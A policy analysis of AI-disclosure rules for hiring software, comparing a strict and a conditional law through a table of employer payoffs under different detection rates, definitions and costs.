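A wide definition with only a light duty attached has a different problem. If 95 of 100 job advertisements carry the same AI notice, applicants will stop reading it. But employers might also lose fewer applicants, because someone who sees the notice everywhere can't avoid AI by applying elsewhere. Opposition to GM food in Vermont fell when labels appeared on many products at once. Legislatures could also use more than one definition, requiring a short notice for any real AI influence and reserving audits or extra liability for software that rejects people without human review.

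### Two designs compared

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two laws. The *strict* law imposes the liability gap of 60 on all AI use, fines concealment 700, and has a definition that catches 85% of nominal reviewers. The *conditional* law imposes the 60 only on AI use that a firm should have disclosed and didn't, fines concealment 300, and has a definition that catches 50% of nominal reviewers. Under both laws, the detection probability is 0.1, and a firm that tries to relabel and fails incurs the liability but not the fine.

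The table gives what the employer earns from disclosing, hiding and relabelling, in that order, and then its best choice.

| Situation | Strict law | Conditional law |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 20, 17, 17: disclose | 80, 57, 45: disclose |
| Detection is half as likely | 20, 56, 17: hide | 80, 76, 45: disclose |
| The definition catches half as many reviewers | 20, 17, 51: relabel | 80, 57, 65: disclose |
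| Disclosure costs 40 in lost applicants, not 20 | 0, 15, 0: hide | 60, 55, 35: disclose |
| The software is worth 50, not 100 | −30, −33, −33: give up AI | 30, 7, −5: disclose |

Both laws produce disclosure if the legislature has guessed every number correctly, but the strict law does so by a margin of only 3, so almost any mistake makes it fail. The conditional law still works after any one of these mistakes, even though its fine is less than half as large. It fails if the disclosure penalty rises above about 46, or if several mistakes occur together.

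The conditional law encourages disclosure by waiving the extra 60 for employers that disclose. Whether that waiver is a drawback depends on whether ordinary law already makes employers pay for the harm their software does. Take the employer whose software is worth 50. If the software does 60 of harm to applicants and ordinary law would never make the employer pay for it, the employer should give up the software, but only the strict law would make it do so. Under the conditional law, it could post a notice on its website and go on doing more harm than good. If ordinary law already makes the employer pay for the harm, the 60 is an extra charge, and the strict law makes the employer give up a useful tool without any benefit.

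A legislature often won't know which of these is true when it writes the law. The conditional law would at least help it find out, because researchers could compare the decisions of employers that openly use AI with those of employers that don't. The legislature could then add liability for the uses that turned out badly. Under a strict law with weak detection, many employers that appeared not to use AI would be secretly using the same software, which would distort the comparison.
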